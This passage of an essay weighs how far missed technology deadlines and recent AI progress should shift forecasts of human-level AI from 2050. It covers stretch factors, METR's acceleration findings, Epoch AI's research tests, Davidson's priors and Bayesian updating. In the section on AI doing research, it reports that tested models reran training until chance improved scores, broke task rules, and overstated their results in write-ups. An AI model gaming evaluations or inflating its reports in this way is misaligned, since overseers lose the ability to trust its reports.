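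A defender of the comparison can also argue that an unsolved research problem should be harder to date than a rollout, so if governments struggle to date rollouts, there is little reason to trust anyone's date for human-level AI. In 1997, US officials could have worked out roughly when people would replace their televisions. The Japanese government did, and largely met its date. Nobody can make such a calculation for human-level AI, because nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how long each will take to find.

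The argument is a good reason to be less sure of 2050, but human-level AI could arrive earlier as well as later. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested that a proof was not close, but 14 years later a mathematician proved it with Claude's help, according to Inc. Russia. Uncertainty about research should widen the range of dates around 2050, but it should not move the middle of the range later without a further reason to expect delay.

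### What other comparisons would suggest

Television is only one possible comparison, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 predicted human-level AI in 2050, as Cotra did for a similar milestone. A critic could multiply the forecaster's 30 years by the stretch factor from a past case.

| Past case | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Stretch factor | Adjusted date for AI |
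|---|---|---|---|---|
| US digital television, 1997 target | 9¾ years | 12 years | 1.25 | About 2057 |
| US digital television, 15-year plan, counted from April 1997 | 15 years | 12 years | 0.8 | About 2044 |
| Controlled fusion | 20 years | 67 years | 3.4 | About 2120 |
| Powered flight | 50 years | 2 years | 0.05 | About 2021 |

The fusion prediction comes from the physicist Homi Bhabha, who told a United Nations conference in 1955 that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The table counts this as achieved in December 2022, when a Californian laboratory first got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target. The factor would be larger if the test were a commercial fusion power station. The flight prediction comes from Wilbur Wright, who later recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly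 for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903.

The table shows how much the date for human-level AI depends on which comparison a critic chooses. Even digital television alone gives a date before or after 2050, depending on which plan the critic uses. The table is unsuitable for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because fusion and flight are famous examples precisely because their predictions were so wrong, and the flight row gives a date that has already passed.

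It makes more sense to compare AI with past technologies on the features that affected their timing. Human-level AI is a research problem, which makes it more like fusion or flight than like television. All three have examples in nature, since the sun runs on fusion, birds fly and people think, so knowing that human-level AI is possible does not make either fusion or flight the better comparison. The time and money needed for each new attempt may matter more. The Wrights could build a new glider each year and learn from its failures, while a major fusion experiment can take decades to build. AI is somewhere in between, since a researcher can test a small idea in hours, but developing a leading model now costs billions of dollars.

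Trends in computing are a different kind of comparison because they don't include a predicted date that could be moved later. They can be used to estimate when a given amount of computation will become affordable, but not how much human-level AI needs.

Driverless cars may be the closest case, since they take over a human skill and must cope with rare situations. But they do not settle the matter either, because executives' dates were much too early, while Brooks's date for one kind of taxi service was probably much too late.

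### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for slow change, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published it with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its largest effects on the economy and society will take decades, as those of earlier technologies did. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity as a normal technology too.

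*AI as Normal Technology* divides progress into four stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, adoption is the decision to use those products, and in adaptation people change what they do to suit the technology. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in a set of slides of the same title. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the innovation, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. In the adaptation stage, software might become extremely personalised.

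Each stage limits how quickly the next can follow, so a better model does not immediately change the economy. Narayanan also notes in his slides that tests of a model do not show whether products based on it are useful. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he said there were so many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects that the change would take "decades, not months or years".

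Figures from late 2026 give this view some support. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune reported in December that a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures, and that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, published in November, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian Lee Vinsel calls the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

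AI adoption can look fast next to the spread of electric motors, but the two measures are not really comparable. AI reached a quarter of American businesses about four years after the release of ChatGPT, whereas electric motors still supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899, more than a decade after the first reliable ones. However, a firm can count as a user of AI while changing little about how it works, whereas a motor counted towards the share of power only if it was driving machines. The difference between daily and occasional use suggests that AI has spread widely without yet changing most jobs much.

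Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified that their argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who came round to their view after GPT-5 proved disappointing may have misunderstood that view. Other essays they list in *At a glance* argue that no level of AI ability will lead to sudden effects, and that coding agents have not replaced software engineers and won't.

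In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework was correct unless there was a future break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took that possibility seriously but did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

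Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is of limited use for dating human-level AI because most of it is about other questions. They describe a future in which AI is far more advanced than today's and people are still mostly in charge of it, but they give no probabilities. The limits they describe on how fast products are developed and adopted would not stop a laboratory from building a machine that met the survey definition of HLMI, so someone could accept everything they write about diffusion and still expect HLMI well before 2050. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a weaker objection. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but is not evidence against the essay.

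### Faster progress in the laboratory

The first argument for an earlier date is investment. Second Thoughts reports that the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Television manufacturers never had comparable growth. But it may not last, because some of it came from factories, chips and digital text that already existed, and developers can take advantage of these only once.

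AI progress has also clearly accelerated on several measures, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, apparently beginning with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The report warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation nonprofit METR, adds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

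Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that progress in algorithms has dominated the growth in AI models' abilities in recent years. He compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it is trained further for particular kinds of work. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests, which means the gains came after pretraining.

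Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. That is less than a hundred times Cotra's lifetime anchor, the smallest of her six estimates of the computation that transformative AI would need. She gave that anchor a weight of only 5%. If models trained with so little computation are close to human-level AI, most of her estimates were much too high and 2050 is probably too late. But the amount of computation is weak evidence about the date if the models still lack something important.

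AI could also speed up the search for better AI methods. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects this could make progress faster even if training runs hardly grow. Digital television did not speed up its own rollout in this way, because digital sets did not help anyone make new ones.

#### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

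The best evidence on this comes from METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR was confident the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computation used for training.

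Different measures give very different impressions of how much AI is helping.

| Measure at Anthropic | How many times faster |
|---|---|
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, compared with having no AI | About 12 |
| Code added per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–24 | 8 |
| A researcher's total output, as inferred from the code | More than 2 |
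| Rise in test scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 |

METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought in informal polls. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR inferred the figure for researchers' output by assuming that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. The lower figures are the most useful for forecasting, because a researcher who writes code eight times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next, much as a factory with a new motor still had its old shafts and belts.

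Even a doubling in the pace of progress could bring a forecast date much closer. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks human-level AI is 24 years away at the old pace, which puts it in 2050. If progress doubles in speed and stays that fast, the wait falls to 12 years and the date moves to 2038. A speedup of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, would put the date at about 2044, and a speedup of 3 times, the high end, would put it at about 2034. The calculation assumes that progress on everything still missing, including physical work, speeds up as much as the test scores have. It also double-counts any acceleration the forecaster had already expected.

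METR's evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR also warned that the test scores may exaggerate the real improvement, because they come from tasks that are easy to check. On the other hand, METR takes no payment for its work, and it said Anthropic's own public report in August had understated the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

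### Whether AI can do the research itself

Speeding up researchers is a much smaller achievement than replacing them. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on AI chips, no internet access, and a strong existing method to beat. The human method they had to match lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen the paper describing it.

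Both models fell far short of the human method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, but it also made training slower. After correcting for the extra time and leaving out a part that broke the rules of the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both made their results look better than they were in their write-ups.

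Newer models had probably seen the human method during training, but they did not fully solve the task either. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as coming up with one.

In another study, two AI agents each had six days and $3,000 to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. They read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 (R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). The agents were bad at recognising that an approach had failed. Neither spent even half its money, and one declared its project finished seven hours early. AI models have also had difficulty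 with ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

These results are compatible with METR's. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's assistance, and an assistant can save a good researcher a great deal of time without being able to run a project. As long as people have to choose the experiments and check the results, they limit how fast research can go. If AI could do that work too, progress might keep accelerating, and a date for human-level AI based on any past technology could be far too late.

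Neither research test is large enough to show how distant that point is. One compared the models with a single human method, and the other used only two research questions. Owen and Bye call recent progress exceptionally fast and plan to repeat their test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but that date is a target, which is weaker evidence than a forecast with a probability.

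### Feasibility and widespread use

Missed deadlines for past technologies do not show that 2050 is too early for the first human-level AI. Overconfidence and commercial incentives can make developers promise a working machine too soon, and rare hard cases can delay the machine itself. These are good reasons to doubt a company's claim that AI will do every job within two years, especially if the jobs include plumbing and cooking. But they are much weaker reasons to push back a median forecast of 2050, because the people who gave that date had mostly allowed for slow progress already. Television adds little to the case for a later date, since its deadlines came after the main invention. AI's growing contribution to research could also bring the date forward.

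The premises hold up much better for widespread use. Firms have to reorganise their work, replace equipment and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and confident forecasters have often underestimated how long such changes take. If HLMI first becomes feasible in 2042, the median date in the latest large survey, only eight years remain until 2050. Electric motors took about two decades to go from less than 5% of factory power to half. At that pace, it would be about 2062 before human-level AI was doing half of the work it was capable of. For machines to replace most workers by 2050, HLMI would have to arrive much earlier than 2042 or spread much faster than electric motors did.

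Human-level AI might well spread faster than earlier technologies did. A machine that could do every task could do much of the work that usually slows adoption, such as rewriting a firm's software, training its managers and planning a new factory. With electric motors, people had to redesign the buildings themselves. But courts would still have to decide who is liable when a machine makes a mistake, and voters could still insist that people keep certain jobs. How much the past delays apply to AI depends largely on whether the slowest steps are work that machines can do or decisions that people want to keep for themselves.

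## How far a poor track record should move a forecast

Someone who thinks past delays apply to human-level AI has to decide how many years to add to a forecast. The simplest method is to multiply the forecast's predicted wait by the stretch factor of earlier predictions (their actual wait divided by their predicted wait).

### Stretch factors for television and chess

The FCC's 1997 target for ending analogue television has a stretch factor of about 1.25, because the switch took 12.2 years instead of the planned 9.75. Measuring to the date a typical station switched, rather than the last one, makes little difference, because 971 stations, more than half of the total, switched on the final day, according to the FCC's *Full-Power TV Broadcasters Go All-Digital* (2009).

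The choice of prediction matters much more, since the factor is only about 0.8 when measured against the FCC's earlier 15-year plan. On the day the FCC chose 2006 as the switch-off date, its chairman, Reed Hundt, said in the FCC's *Commission Adopts Rules for Digital Television Service* (1997) that the old plan would have recovered 72 MHz of airwaves in 15 years, while the new one would recover 60 MHz immediately and another 78 MHz in ten years. He was proud of the shorter wait, and the switch-off now counts as late because it is measured against the new plan.

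Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, so the prediction has a stretch factor of about 4. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) records that Simon added a condition, that the rules must not bar computers from competing, but this does not explain the delay.

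In a 1998 email exchange (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon called his predictions from that talk "a highly successful exercise in futurology" despite the delay, and said he would make them again. A stretch factor measures only timing, so it leaves out that he was right to expect a computer champion at all.

### Unfinished cases

South Africa hasn't yet ended analogue broadcasts, so its final stretch factor is unknown. Sowetan's *Out with analogue in with digital* (2007) reported that the cabinet decided in February 2007 to end them on 1 November 2011, a predicted wait of 4.7 years. By early December 2026 the country had waited 19.8 years, so the factor is at least 4.2, and it rises by about 0.2 with each further year of delay.

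BusinessTech's *15 years late, and no end in sight* lists more than a dozen switch-off dates that have passed since 2011. According to *Digital migration progress* (Mzekandaba, 2026), officials told parliament in August 2026 that they could not find 52,869 of the households that had registered for a subsidised converter box.

This factor also depends on the starting date. The government did not publish its full policy until September 2008, when the deadline was 3.1 years away. If we count from then, the factor is already 5.8.

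The Philippines has a much milder case, which is still unfinished. In November 2025 its regulator gave stations in and around Manila 12 months to switch from analogue, then moved the deadline from 22 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Analog TV stays on until Jan. 15 as NTC extends shutdown*, 2026). If the new date holds, the factor will be about 1.15. About 1.1 million households in the area still relied on analogue television, so another delay would not be surprising.

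Leaving out unfinished projects makes the average duration too low, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be missing. Suppose a government starts five projects in 2000 and expects each to take ten years. Three take 8, 10 and 15 years. The other two are still unfinished in 2026 and will take 40 and 60 years.

| Method used in 2026 | Average stretch factor |
|---|---|
| Leave out the unfinished projects | 1.1 |
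| Count the unfinished projects as if they had ended in 2026 | 1.7 |
| True average, known only in 2060 | 2.7 |

Looking only at the finished projects makes the government's estimates seem nearly perfect. Including the time spent so far on unfinished projects is better, but still gives too low an average. If one of the projects never finishes, there is no true average.

The median avoids most of this problem. The middle project took 15 years, so the median factor is 1.5. This figure is already final in 2026 because both unfinished projects have run longer than 15 years.

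But the median can be used only if at least half of the projects have finished. Of the 58 forecasts from groups of experts in Mullins's final sample, only 19 had come true. Some of the rest may have been wrong, and nobody can yet say how late the typical forecast will be.

### Applying the factors to 2050

Müller and Bostrom finished their survey in 2013, and three of their four groups gave a median date of about 2050, then 37 years away. The table shows those 37 years multiplied by each stretch factor.

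| Past prediction | Stretch factor | Adjusted wait from 2013 | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US television, 15-year plan | 0.8 | 30 years | 2043 |
| US television, 1997 target | 1.25 | 46 years | 2059 |
| Chess champion | 4 | 148 years | 2161 |
| South African television | At least 4.2 | At least 156 years | 2169 or later |

The three finished cases give dates 118 years apart, and two of them are about the same event. Averaging does not help, because including or leaving out one chess prediction moves the answer by 37 years. The mean of the three factors is about 2, which gives 2088, but without chess the mean is about 1.03, which gives 2051.

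Three cases would be too few to show a bias even if someone had picked them at random. A forecaster who is equally likely to be early or late has a one-in-eight chance of being late all three times.

The adjusted date also depends on when the forecast was made. With a factor of 1.25, a forecast of 2050 made in 2013 becomes 2059, but the same forecast made in 2026 becomes 2056, because the factor multiplies 24 years instead of 37. A critic should therefore apply the factor to people's latest forecasts, not to old ones they may have revised.

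### Moving the date or widening the range

A larger record could still justify a correction, but the correction depends on the direction of the errors. If events mostly happen later than a forecaster predicted, her median date should move later. If they happen early about as often as late, her median should stay where it is, but she should give a wider range of dates.

Ada and Ben are two invented forecasters. In 2026 each says that human-level AI will most likely arrive around 2050, with a 10% chance before 2040 and a 10% chance after 2060. Each has made five earlier forecasts on other subjects. The last column of the table shows the new 24-year wait multiplied by the stretch factor from each earlier forecast.

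| Forecaster | Stretch factors of five earlier forecasts | Dates they imply for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2 | 2048, 2055, 2057, 2062, 2074 |
| Ben | 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25, 2 | 2038, 2045, 2050, 2056, 2074 |

Ada was late four times out of five. Her median factor is 1.3, so an observer who trusts this record should move her median date from 2050 to 2057.

Ben's median factor is 1, so his date stays at 2050. But his errors were larger than his range allows. One of the five implied dates falls before 2040 and another after 2060, which suggests a chance of roughly 20% at each end instead of 10%. The correction therefore doubles the chance that human-level AI arrives before 2040. A record like his is also a reason to take early arrival more seriously, although people usually cite bad forecasts as a reason to expect technology later.

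Averages can hide the difference between Ada and Ben. The mean of Ben's factors is 1.11, which would move his date to about 2053 even though he was early as often as late. An event can take many times as long as predicted, but the time it takes can't fall below zero, so a few long delays pull the mean up.

Five forecasts are also weak evidence that Ada tends to be late. A forecaster with no such tendency would be late at least four times out of five about 19% of the time, so an observer might reasonably move her date by less than seven years. Being late 16 times out of 20 would be much stronger evidence, because a forecaster with no such tendency would be late that often less than 1% of the time.

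The track records in the large collections of technology forecasts look like Ben's, though the predicted inventions that still don't exist make them somewhat more like Ada's. The executives who predicted driverless cars had a much worse record than Ada, so their dates need a large adjustment.

The poor record of past technology predictions suggests shifting the forecasts in surveys of AI researchers only modestly, if at all, and widening their range if it is too narrow. The range in the 2023 survey already covered more than 150 years. Counting how often events fall outside such a range tests whether it is too narrow. In Alexander's scoring of forecasts for narrow tasks, the 2016 respondents' ranges held up well, but many milestones came before the 2022 respondents' ranges began. Those errors are a reason to extend the range to earlier dates, not later ones.

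### An estimate from the length of the search

Another possible reason to expect human-level AI late is that people have been trying and failing to build it since 1956. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson calculated how much this failure should count. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

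He began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure someone could be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. After *N* sunrises, Laplace put the probability at (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). This is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

Applied to AGI after 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 the chance of success was 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that quickly, so Davidson kept the method but started from a much lower chance.

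#### Deriving the formula

Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. The chance of success between the end of 2026 and the end of 2050 then follows in four steps.

1. Treat the starting chance as one imaginary success in 300 imaginary years. Every real year of failure adds a year but no success. After 70 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 370.
2. The chance of failure in that year is 369/370. If it fails, the chance of failure in the following year is 370/371, and so on up to 392/393 in the 24th year.
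3. Multiply the 24 fractions to get the chance that every year fails. The bottom of each fraction cancels the top of the next, which leaves 369/393.
4. Subtract this from 1. The chance of success within the 24 years is 24/393, or about 6%.

In general, if the first-year chance was 1 in *N* and *n* years have failed, then

chance of success in the next *k* years = *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the result is 24/193, or about 12%.

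Under the formula, 70 years of failure should matter little to someone who expected a long search. In 1956, a person who started at 1 in 300 would have put the chance of success in the next 24 years at 24/323, or 7.4%. After 70 years of failure, that person would put the chance for the next 24 years at 6.1%. A person who started at 1 in 100 would have gone from 19.5% to 12.4%, a larger fall because the failure was more surprising. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

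#### Choosing the starting chance

The answer depends heavily on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated by comparing AGI with four kinds of past or current research.

| Comparison | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field tried to build | 1 in 300 as a cautious estimate, 1 in 50 as an optimistic one | Most |
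| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Other high-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Weakly |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the first comparison he listed 11 successful efforts, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that never succeeded, and he tried to allow for this in his cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but he doubted that proving one is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

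#### Davidson's results

Counting calendar years gives 1960, when the field was tiny, the same weight as 2020. Davidson therefore also counted growth in the total amount of AI research and in the computation used to develop AI. Both were growing fast, so the next few years would contain many more "attempts" than a typical earlier period. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computation.

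He then combined the three methods and allowed some probability that AGI is impossible.

| Estimate | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 8% | 20% |
| High | 18% | 35% |

Davidson also calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI, partly because fewer years would remain.

#### What the method leaves out

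Davidson's method deliberately ignores evidence about AI itself, including what current systems can do, how quickly they are improving, how much computation AGI might need and what experts expect. A year in which AI proved a famous theorem but fell short of AGI would count as a failure, just like a year in which it achieved nothing. In 2021 he thought that ignoring this evidence made his estimates for the next few years too high, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

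The method also assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary on LessWrong, objected that there was no clear first attempt and that it made no sense to give one a probability. Davidson accepted that the assumption was unrealistic but argued that it made little difference. He also tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. This gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about 50 years the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other, provided both gave AGI the same chance in the first century. Choosing that first-century chance is still a matter of judgement, which is the stronger part of the commenter's objection.

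Davidson offered his figures only as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI.

### Adding the evidence from recent progress

Bayes' rule is the standard way to make that adjustment. It uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = starting odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

The fraction in brackets measures the strength of the evidence. Here "true" means that human-level AI arrives by 2050, and the evidence is the rapid progress of the past few years. The inputs below are illustrative because nobody has measured them.

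Suppose someone starts with a 12% chance that human-level AI will arrive by 2050, as Davidson's method gives with a first-year chance of 1 in 100. She thinks there was a 50% chance of seeing such rapid progress by now if human-level AI will arrive by 2050, but only a 10% chance if it won't. The evidence therefore has a strength of 5 (50% divided by 10%).

Human-level AI arrives by 2050 in 120 of 1,000 imaginary worlds. Rapid progress has happened in 60 of those 120 and in 88 of the other 880. She now knows she lives in one of these 148 worlds, and human-level AI arrives by 2050 in 60 of them, so her new probability is about 41%.

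The table repeats the calculation for other inputs. The 50% row is for someone who accepted 2050 as a median date before seeing the evidence.

| Starting chance of arrival by 2050 | Evidence twice as likely if true | Five times as likely | Twenty times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11% | 24% | 56% |
| 12% | 21% | 41% | 73% |
| 50% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

The results run from 11% to 95%. Two people can agree about everything AI has done since 2022 and still differ this much, because they started from different odds or disagree about how surprising the progress would be if human-level AI were far away. Someone who thinks robots will be the slowest part might expect great progress in mathematics whether human-level AI is near or far, and so give that progress a strength close to 1. Many early researchers would have given Deep Blue's victory too high a strength, which is a reason for caution.

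Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose four test results are each twice as likely if human-level AI will arrive by 2050 as if it will not. If the results are independent, their combined strength is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16, which raises a 12% chance to 69%. But if all four came from the same improvement in language models, they may amount to only one piece of evidence with a strength of 2, which would raise the chance only to 21%. Someone who takes her starting chance from a recent survey also counts evidence twice if she then raises it because of progress the respondents had already seen.

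Some recent evidence suggests a later date. In Epoch AI's test, AI failed to invent a good new training method. If that failure was half as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2050 as in one where it doesn't, the evidence has a strength of 0.5 and would lower the 41% in the worked example to about 25%.

The late end of analogue television was about as likely whether human-level AI is near or far, so as direct evidence it has a strength close to 1 and hardly changes the odds. A poor record among AI forecasters, however, reduces the weight an observer should give to their dates. If researchers would have said 2050 whatever the true date, their answers also have a strength of 1, and she should return to the odds she held before asking them. If she started from Davidson's 6%, 2050 will then look too early, but it could look too late if she had other reasons to expect human-level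 AI soon.
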